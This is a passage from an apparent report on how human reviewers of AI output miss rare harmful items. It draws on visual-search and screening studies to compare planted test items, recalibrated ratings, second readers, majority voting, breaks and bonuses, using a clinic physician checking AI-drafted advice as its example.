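Laboratory experiments offer a better test of whether extra targets help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and his colleagues added short bursts of frequent targets to a search for rare ones. Participants first trained on 300 images of luggage, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 images without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted this search, in which half the images contained a target and participants learned after each answer whether they were right.

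With the bursts, participants did not miss a larger share of rare targets than of frequent ones. But they raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the same trade-off in an experiment by Schwark and colleagues, who falsely told people that they had missed a target on 20% of the images they had correctly judged to contain none.

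In two later, more encouraging studies, Wolfe, Evans and their colleagues gave bursts to cytologists and newly trained airport officers, and d′ rose as well. The officers searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. Their improvement carried over to the fifth set, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts improve d′ only in tasks where the rarity of targets had reduced it.

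The benefit may not last long. Chen and Howe cite experiments in which the effect of a high-prevalence block wore off over a few dozen trials. If the same happens with reading, a burst at the start of the morning would help the physician with only the first few dozen of her 200 drafts. Repeating the bursts adds a lot of work, since the 2007 design added 400 images to every 1,000.

### Which targets benefit from planting

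Becker and colleagues tested whether planted items scattered singly through the work, as at airports, improve detection as much as a burst does. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays, which gave no feedback. The researchers scattered 50 planted displays among these, each of which contained a T and gave feedback. This raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays about as much as a single burst of 50 displays did.

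The second experiment is more relevant to a reviewer who must watch for several kinds of harm, because it used two targets, a T and an O. Each appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary displays. The researchers added 50 planted displays and varied how many contained each target. The table shows the change in a target's hit rate on ordinary displays, divided by the standard deviation of that change across participants. The middle column counts ordinary and planted displays together.

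| Share of planted displays with this target | Share of all displays with it | Change in its hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16, possibly chance |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Detection generally improved more for targets that the researchers planted more often, and it did not improve for a target they never planted. That target became slightly rarer, falling from 10% to 7.5% of all displays, because the researchers had planted the other one. The value for 50% may look too large beside the one for 80% because it averages both targets for each person and so contains less random variation.

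An eye-tracking experiment with 32 people suggests why the benefit was so specific. When 80% of the planted displays contained one target and 20% the other, the overall hit rate rose from 68% to 76%. Participants looked at about as many shapes as before when no target was present, but they looked first at those resembling the more frequently planted target. The share of target displays in which they never looked at the target fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. How often they looked straight at a target and failed to recognise it did not reliably change.

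Feedback was not essential. In a final experiment with 81 people, some received no feedback on the planted displays and could not tell them from ordinary ones. Across both groups, the hit rate for the more often planted target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rise for the other target, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making a target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because participants without it missed about 30% of the planted targets, and a target they miss cannot change their expectations.

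Whether planting improved d′ is less clear. Becker and colleagues think it may have, because hits rose and false alarms did not, but false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′. In the final experiment, a change of criterion alone could have produced the whole gain in hits while raising false alarms only from 1% to about 1.5%, an increase that could have gone undetected.

Real targets are rarely as different as a T and an O, so planting one kind of error might also help reviewers find similar ones. In the 2007 study, as Chen and Howe describe it, people found a rare tool more often when another tool was common, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planted overdoses might help the physician notice other wrong doses, but they would probably not help much with mixed-up patient records.

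### Planted cancers in place of a second reader

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe wanted to know whether the second reader's time would be better spent on planted cancers. In a laboratory version of this system, two students independently searched each image, and a reviewer settled disagreements. Targets appeared in 4% of the images.

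In the alternative system, only one student searched each image. The students used the time saved to search extra images, called catch trials, which always contained a target, and they received feedback on these. This raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Chen and Howe told the students what the extra images were for, since a hospital could not deceive its radiologists about their purpose.

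When the targets were letters, the catch trials probably raised both the hit rate (odds of about 9 to 1) and the false alarm rate (6 to 1). The evidence that they raised d′ was weaker (about 3 to 1). In a second experiment, which used blurred discs that looked more like tumours, the hit rate again seemed to rise, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and there was no sign that d′ improved. Chen and Howe therefore advised against trying catch trials in a clinic.

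The result is weaker evidence about planting in general. The comparison was with a second reader rather than a single unaided reader, and only 14 students made the initial searches in each experiment. The two systems also had different rules for confirming a flag, which may have affected the false alarm rates. Still, the contrast between the letters and the discs suggests that extra hits come with more false alarms when targets are hard to recognise, as the blurred discs were and as a plausible but wrong dose would be.

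### Balanced feedback and recalibrated ratings

Another approach is to change how people report their judgments and then correct the reports. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* describes a field experiment in which 290 people competed for small prizes on DiagnosUs, a platform for labelling medical images. They looked for blasts, a type of cancerous white blood cell, which made up 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images they saw, mixed in at random, already had known labels and were used to give feedback and determine the prizes.

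The researchers made blasts 20% of the known cases for some participants and 50% for others. Some participants answered yes or no, while others rated the probability that a cell was a blast. When 20% of the known cases were blasts, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the other images and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the harmless cells. Raising that share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. It also raised the share of blasts among all the images from 20% to 30%, so the experiment does not separate the effect of feedback from that of prevalence.

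The researchers then used the known cases to correct the probability ratings. If p is the original rating, the corrected rating f(p) satisfies:

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The known cases determine α and β. A positive β raises all the ratings, and an α above 1 moves them further from 50%. If α is 2 and β is 2.2, for example, a rating of 10% stays at 10%, but one of 36% becomes 74%. If the platform flags everything above 50%, the correction makes it flag more doubtful cases, but not those that people confidently dismissed.

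The researchers first corrected each person's ratings separately. With 20% blasts among the known cases, this raised the individual miss rate to about 60%. Someone who labelled the minimum of 200 images had seen only about 13 known blasts, too few for a stable correction. The researchers then averaged nine people's corrected ratings for each image. These averages were still too low, since about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. Correcting the averages as well reduced the miss rate to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Combining nine yes-or-no answers instead missed 28% of blasts.

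A miss rate of 9% is impressive, but it was measured at a prevalence of 20%, which is far above the rates likely for AI output. With the same error rates, the service with 10 million outputs a day would catch 91 of its 100 harmful outputs and wrongly flag about 300,000 harmless ones. Nine people would also have to read each output.

The correction depends on prevalence. If 20% of the clinic's known cases were harmful but only 1% of its real drafts were, β would have to be about 3.2 lower for the corrected ratings to be true probabilities, even if the physician rated drafts the same way. A rating of 74% would then become about 10%. The clinic would therefore need to set its threshold for flagging drafts far below 50%, based on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

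### Choosing and disguising planted drafts

To measure its physician's hit rate, the clinic should first list the harms it wants her to catch. It can then make planted drafts by changing one detail in a real draft, such as a decimal point in a dose, and asking two pharmacists to confirm that the change would harm the patient. A test built only from errors that reviewers have already caught would be too easy, so the clinic should also include errors found through complaints or incident reports.

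The accuracy of the measured hit rate depends on the mix of easy and hard errors in the planted drafts, as well as the number of drafts. Suppose the physician catches 90% of the easy errors and 50% of the hard ones. If half of the planted drafts contain easy errors, her measured hit rate will be about 70%. If only a tenth of the real harmful drafts do, her true hit rate is 54%. The clinic should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of error, and combine them only if it has some idea of how common each kind is among real harmful drafts.

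Planted drafts must look like all the others and come with a consistent patient record. The physician may know that the clinic plants drafts, but not which ones. The software must stop every planted draft from reaching a patient, even if she approves it. To test whether she can recognize planted drafts, the clinic can make harmless changes to other drafts, such as replacing one correct dose with another. If the physician flags these more often than untouched drafts, she is probably reacting to signs of editing.

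Once a physician has learned from feedback that a draft was planted, the clinic should not use it to test that physician again. If reviewers discuss their cases, the clinic should retire the draft altogether. Variations on an old draft help only if they don't share an obvious giveaway, such as the same invented patient.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* recommends using separate items for measurement and feedback. Targets should be as rare among the measurement items as they are in real work, but can be more common among the feedback items. Feedback should concentrate on harmful drafts, because Lyu and colleagues found that feedback on every item made people stricter when targets were rare. In the clinic, the physician could learn immediately which drafts were planted for feedback, but learn which were planted for measurement only after the test ends.

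### How many to plant

Suppose the physician reads 200 drafts per session, and the clinic adds one planted draft to each session. The share of harmful drafts rises from 1% to about 1.5%, which is unlikely to change her behaviour much, but the clinic needs 50 sessions to collect 50 results. The service with 10 million outputs could collect 50 results in a day by planting 50 harmful outputs in its filtered queue of 10,090. This would raise the share of harmful outputs in the queue from 0.9% to 1.4%.

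Measurement is much harder in the unfiltered stream, where only one output in 100,000 is harmful. Planting one harmful item per 1,000 outputs would make harmful outputs about a hundred times as common as they are, which could make the measured hit rate too high. Planting fewer would reduce this error, but the service would have to wait longer for enough results.

To raise detection, the clinic would have to plant far more harmful drafts. About 1,000 for every 10,000 real drafts would bring the harmful share to 10%. If this lowered the physician's criterion from 0.8 to 0.4 and left her d′ at 2.56, she would catch about 13 more of the 100 real harmful drafts but wrongly flag about 275 more harmless ones. She would also have to read the planted drafts. The extra work may be worthwhile if a wrong dose could kill, but probably not if most of the errors are missing caveats.

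### Reporting the hit rate with its uncertainty

If the physician catches 35 of 50 planted drafts, her measured hit rate is 70%. The clinic should report a range as well, because another 50 drafts of the same kinds would probably give a different result. For a measured hit rate h from n planted drafts, a standard 95% range, the Wilson interval, is:

[h + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n)

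| Planted drafts caught | Measured hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56–81% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63–76% |

Fifty planted items are enough for some decisions. If reviewers read 1,000 outputs and flag none, the upper bound on prevalence is 0.43% at a hit rate of 70%. The bound would be 0.53% at the low end of the interval for the hit rate and 0.37% at the high end. This uncertainty would seldom change what an organisation does.

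Fifty planted drafts are too few to show whether a reviewer has become worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in hit rate from 70% to 60%, the clinic would need about 350 planted drafts in each period it compared. Rules like those at airports can therefore penalize reviewers who were merely unlucky. Suppose the clinic retrains any reviewer who catches fewer than 30 of 50 planted drafts in a month. A reviewer with a steady hit rate of 70% would have about a 5% chance of failing in any month, but a 44% chance of failing at least once in a year.

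### Harms that nobody thought to plant

The interval of 56–81% allows for chance in which drafts the clinic planted and which the physician caught. It assumes that the planted drafts are a fair sample of the harmful ones. If the model starts making a kind of error that nobody at the clinic has imagined, no planted draft will contain it, and the measured hit rate will not measure how often the physician would recognise it.

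Suppose a fifth of the harmful drafts contain unfamiliar kinds of error. If the reviewer catches 70% of the other harmful drafts, her overall hit rate could be anywhere from 56%, if she catches none of the unfamiliar errors, to 76%, if she catches them all. Planting thousands more of the familiar errors would not narrow this range. In practice, the clinic would also not know what share of the harmful drafts contained unfamiliar errors.

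The clinic can partly remedy this by asking people outside it to write harmful drafts without seeing its list. If the physician catches 70% of the clinic's planted drafts but only 40% of the outsiders' drafts, the list is probably too narrow or its items are too easy. The clinic can also add any new kind of error that patients or colleagues report. Neither method will find an error that outsiders don't think of and patients don't notice, such as advice that slightly worsens a slow disease.

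Planting might even make unfamiliar harms harder to find. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, any drop in detection of the target they never planted was small enough to be chance, but planting did change where people looked first. A physician who mostly sees planted overdoses might turn straight to the numbers and read the rest of a draft less carefully. Nobody seems to have tested this with text. Planting many kinds of error would reduce this risk but leave fewer items for measuring detection of each kind. With fifty planted drafts and ten kinds of error, there are only five drafts of each kind. Even if the physician missed all five, her true hit rate for that kind could be as high as 43%.

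## Second reviewers, breaks, instructions and pay

Once the clinic knows how many harmful drafts its physician misses, it can try to lower that number without planting hundreds more harmful drafts. It could hire a second reader, change the instructions or working hours, or pay for good results.

### How much a second reader adds

If two physicians read every draft and each independently misses 30% of the harmful ones, together they miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). The clinic gets this benefit only if it holds back every draft that either physician flags, including both physicians' false alarms.

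The table compares several rules for 10,000 drafts, of which 100 are harmful. Each reader wrongly flags 2% of the harmless drafts, about the same rate as the physician whose criterion had risen to 0.8.

| When the clinic holds back a draft | Harmful drafts missed (of 100) | Harmless drafts held back (of 9,900) | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reader flags it | 30 | about 200 | 10,000 |
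| Either of two readers flags it | 9 | about 390 | 20,000 |
| Both of two readers flag it | 51 | about 4 | 20,000 |
| Both flag it, or a third reader does after they disagree | about 22 | about 12 | about 20,430 |
| Any of three readers flags it | about 3 | about 580 | 30,000 |

A single physician could also miss fewer harmful drafts by flagging more readily. But if she flagged enough to hold back 390 harmless drafts, as the pair does, she would still miss about 21 harmful ones. Adding an independent second reader therefore makes the review better at telling harmful drafts from harmless ones, as well as increasing the number of flags.

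A third reader can settle disagreements between the first two, as in breast screening in Victoria. The result is the same as a majority vote of three, but the third reader sees only about 430 drafts. About 10% of those are harmful, a much higher share than in the drafts her colleagues read. She never sees the nine harmful drafts that both of them passed.

### When a majority vote increases misses

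Majority voting works badly when most reviewers miss a target. In the first study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, students judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. They got no feedback after practice, but knew what share of each block was cancerous. When the share was 10%, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. When the researchers combined the answers of three, five or seven students by majority vote, the miss rate rose as the groups grew.

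If each student has the same hit rate h and they decide independently, the hit rate of a majority of three is:

h³ + 3h²(1 − h)

The first term is the chance that all three catch the target, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. With h at 48.9%, a majority of three catches 48.4% of targets, and a majority of seven catches about 47.6%. Flagging a cell whenever either of two students flags it would catch about 74%, but would also cause more false alarms.

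An organisation that used voting would be paying three or seven people to do slightly worse than one. In nearly all the other conditions, individuals were right more often than not, and larger groups made fewer misses and fewer false alarms. When 90% of the cells were cancerous, false alarms rose with group size for the same reason that misses rose when 10% were.

Voting may not help with every kind of error, even when the average hit rate is above 50%. If each physician catches 90% of wrong doses but only 10% of mixed-up patient records, a majority of three catches 97% of the wrong doses and 3% of the mixed-up records. This difference is visible only if hit rates are measured separately for each kind of error.

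### Why two readers miss the same drafts

The 9% figure is probably too low, because some harmful drafts are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half contain obvious errors, which each physician misses 5% of the time, and half contain plausible ones, which each misses 55% of the time. Each physician misses 30% overall, but together they miss about 15%. If both missed the same 30% of harmful drafts, the second reader would catch no additional ones.

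If rarity raises each physician's miss rate from 10% to 30%, the miss rate for a pair of physicians rises from 1% to 9%, even if their misses are fully independent.

*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often misses repeat by showing people the same displays twice. In one experiment, 21 people searched for a T among very similar-looking Ls. In displays of 18 letters, they missed 41% of the targets the first time and 36% the second time. They missed 20% of the targets twice, compared with the 15% expected if the misses had been independent.

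To estimate how much of this was due to the displays, the researchers placed the joint miss rate on a scale from 0 (fully independent) to 1 (the same targets missed every time). The averages across conditions ranged from about 0.1 to 0.3. At those values, two physicians who each miss 30% would jointly miss 11–15%. But the experiments compared people with themselves, and two different people may share fewer misses. Targets were also present in half the displays, so the result may not hold when they are rare.

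People are more likely to miss a target repeatedly when it is hard to see. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which 22 people searched displays that could contain two Ts, with each display shown twice. They missed a T both times on 17.8% of the displays when one T was faint, compared with 4.8% when both were clear. A second physician reviewing the same AI outputs is therefore likely to help most with a wrong dose that her colleague skipped, and least with one that would look plausible to any doctor.

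### What experiments with pairs have found

In an early test published in 2007, Wolfe and his co-authors had two people search the same luggage images. According to Chen and Howe, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, and the pair did no better than the better searcher alone. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search* (2020), describe the same result as a small reduction in misses. They note that participants in that test could not correct accidental responses.

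In their own experiments, participants could correct slips. As in the tests of computer-aided detection, people without medical training searched 1,000 mammograms, 2% of which contained a pasted-in tumour. Some pairs sat at one screen and had to agree on an answer. Others worked in separate rooms, and the researchers counted a tumour as found if either person reported it. The last column of the table gives the square of the individual miss rate.

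| Task with cancer in 2% of images | Cancers missed by individuals | Cancers missed by pairs | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of tumour, same room | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| One kind of tumour, separate rooms | 6.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Several kinds of mass, separate rooms | 17.1% | 4.2–7.5% | 2.9% |

The 12 pairs missed none of the rare cancers in 240 chances, but pairs of independent readers would have missed only about one. In the harder task, pairs missed more cancers than independent pairs would have, as we would expect if some cancers were hard for everyone or some pairs were weaker than others. Individuals wrongly flagged about 7% of the images in that task, so independent pairs would wrongly flag about 13%.

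Pairs who shared a screen seem to have been better at distinguishing cases with a tumour from cases without one, though the evidence was weak. Pairs who worked apart were more willing to report a tumour, but much of that difference comes from the rule that a report from either reader counts. Since pairs in separate rooms missed no more cancers than pairs in the same room, a clinic has little reason to make its physicians confer on every draft. When they confer, one physician can also persuade the other that an odd dose is fine.

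A second reader might make the first one careless. Kunar and colleagues told the participants who worked in separate rooms that someone else would read the same images, and found no reliable change in how fast they answered. But these were paid volunteers in two-hour sessions, and employees might come to rely on a colleague over several months.

Results from breast screening are also mixed. Kunar and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis in which double reading found more cancers and recalled fewer women, and a 2017 review of digital mammography that found no significant difference in cancers found or women recalled. They also cite a Spanish study in which double reading was not worth its cost. Even a useful gain is hard to detect because there are only a few cancers per 1,000 women.

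Two readers could also divide the work by type of error. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites an experiment by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different type than when one person searched for all of them. In the clinic, one physician could check doses against the patient's record while the other looked for missing warnings. The clinic would still pay for two readings but would lose the second chance to catch each error.

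### Asking for the most suspicious item

Changing the instructions costs much less than adding a second reader. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested "similarity search", in which people pick the item in each display that looks most like the target, whether or not a target is there. In three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults, the researchers found strong low-prevalence effects under the usual instructions but detected none with similarity search.

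A baggage screener who picks the most gun-like object in every bag has not identified which bags to open. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore had people decide, as a second step, whether the item they had picked was a target. Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect returned in this yes-or-no decision. This suggests that people can find a rare target and still decline to call it one, as the criterion account predicts.

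A clinic could still use the idea by asking the physician to mark the most doubtful statement in each draft before she decides whether to pass it. Software or a pharmacist could then check the marked doses against the patient's record, without relying on her to judge whether they were wrong. The marks would also help the clinic work out why she missed a planted error, such as a wrong dose. If she marked the dose but passed the draft, she demanded too much evidence before rejecting it. If she marked something else, she probably never read the dose or did not find it odd.

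This has limits that the letter experiments do not show. A harmful draft can be wrong in many ways, so reviewers have no fixed shape to look for, as they would with a T. If the problem is a missing warning, there is also no sentence to mark. Checking one statement in each of 10,000 drafts would also be expensive unless most checks were automatic.

### Remedies that have failed

Many other attempts to make people search more thoroughly have not eliminated the prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues list several, and Chen and Howe add that the result of a forced delay depends on how difficult the task is.

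| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Making people wait before they can answer | Removed hasty errors in easy searches, but did not reduce misses in difficult ones |
| Showing half of the items at a time | The effect remained |
| Showing people which parts of the display they had not looked at | They did not search more thoroughly, and the effect remained |
| Recording people on video | They found more targets overall, but the effect was no smaller |
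| Choosing targets that differ from everything else by a single feature | The effect remained |

Most of these remedies give people more time or show them where to look, but don't give them a reason to expect a target or to accept weaker evidence for one. Keeping the "approve" button inactive for 30 seconds would prevent a physician from clicking by reflex, but she could wait out the delay without reading. Software that shows her which paragraphs she has not scrolled past has a similar weakness, because she could scroll without reading.

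The video result is more useful than its place on the list suggests. Researchers call a remedy a failure if people still miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones, but a clinic would benefit from catching more harmful drafts even if that gap stayed the same. However, being recorded may affect reviewers' morale, and the benefit may fade once they are used to the camera.

### Which rules on breaks the evidence supports

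Reviewers who must approve a live agent's actions within seconds should work in short turns. Detection on such fast-paced tasks often declines within the first half-hour and recovers after a rest, so a limit of 20–30 minutes per turn is reasonable.

There is little evidence for applying the same limit to a physician who reads at her own pace. Breast screening experts and airport screeners showed little or no measurable loss of detection in longer sessions, so the evidence better supports letting her stop when she wants and avoiding quotas that force her to hurry.

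Breaks are unlikely to eliminate the prevalence effect. Kunar and colleagues gave participants a break after every 200 images, but those reading alone still missed 6.5–7.5% of cancers when cancers were rare, compared with less than 0.5% when half the images had one. In one of the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and his co-authors, people working through 1,700 images reported feeling less alert as they went on, but a separate test of alertness showed no decline. The researchers concluded that tiredness alone did not explain the misses.

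If reading drafts resembles reading mammograms, extra breaks will mostly make the physician more willing to flag drafts. Suppose her criterion rises steadily from 0 to 0.2 over 200 drafts, and a 20-minute break returns it to 0. If she took a break after every 50 drafts, then in 10,000 drafts, 100 of them harmful, she would catch one or two more harmful drafts but wrongly flag about 120 more harmless ones. The three breaks would also take an hour of reading time from each 200-draft session.

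The clinic can test its own rule by spreading planted drafts at random through the session and pooling the results over many weeks. The order must be random, because the effect of harder items late in a session can look like tiredness. In one experiment that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalysed, 30 harder bone X-rays came after 30 easier ones.

### Paying people to find rare harm

Rewards can change which targets people look for. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent had people search under time pressure for three possible targets, some rarer than others. In one experiment, the rarer targets were worth more points towards a £25 lottery, and in another all targets were worth the same. People found rare targets faster and missed fewer of them when those targets were worth more, but prevalence still affected performance more than reward did. Each experiment had only 36 online participants and the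 prizes were small, so we can't infer much about how well a salary bonus would work.

Earlier experiments conflict on whether larger rewards restore the detection of rare targets. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite one by Navalpakkam and colleagues in which they did, and two others with contradictory findings. In another experiment by Navalpakkam's group, people combined value and prevalence much as an ideal observer would. That fits the formula for the best criterion, in which a higher value for catching a target offsets its rarity.

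A badly designed bonus can increase misses. At 1% prevalence, a physician who maximizes her correct decisions will pass about 70% of the harmful drafts, so a bonus for accuracy on ordinary work would reward her for missing them. The clinic could instead base the bonus only on drafts whose status it knows, half of them harmful, and mix these unmarked into her work. If she cannot tell which drafts count, she earns the most with a criterion of 0, however rare harmful drafts are in the rest of her work. A few known drafts per session would create this incentive, but scores based on so few would depend heavily on luck.

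Pay must also make careful reading worth the effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's model of the contract between an organisation and the people who oversee its AI. In this model, as the AI becomes more reliable, people spend their effort on outputs that are nearly always correct, and the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply. It may then be rational to delay using a better AI, to prefer a less reliable one that keeps reviewers engaged, or to drop human review and accept occasional failures.

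A hypothetical calculation shows how such costs can arise. Suppose careful reading raises the physician's hit rate from 40% to 70%, and she would need at least $0.50 per draft to make the extra effort. At 1% prevalence, her extra effort prevents harm in 0.3% of drafts. If the clinic pays a bonus for every draft that harms nobody, the bonus must be at least $0.50/0.003, or about $167, and the clinic must pay it for almost every draft. At 0.1% prevalence, the minimum bonus rises to about $1,670.

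Paying only for confirmed catches is far cheaper. The bonus per catch would still have to be $167 at 1% prevalence and $1,670 at 0.1%, but catches are ten times rarer at the lower prevalence, so the average cost is about $1.17 per draft at both. The physician might not accept these terms, since at 0.1% prevalence and 200 drafts a session she would earn a bonus only about once in seven sessions. She would also have a reason to flag everything, unless false alarms carried a penalty.

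Bonuses for catching planted drafts avoid part of this problem, because the clinic decides how common planted drafts are. If it plants one harmful draft per 100, a bonus of $167 for each one caught is enough to make careful reading worthwhile in this example, even if the AI almost never makes a mistake. The scheme fails if the reviewer learns to recognise planted drafts, and no bonus can help her catch an error that she reads carefully and believes is correct.

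In Bastani and Cachon's analysis, AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others is also better than AI that is equally reliable at all of them, because people can concentrate on the likely failures. If a tenth of the clinic's drafts concerned children's doses and included all the harmful ones, the physician could read only those carefully. One in ten of them would be harmful, so the bonus needed per catch would fall from $167 to about $17.
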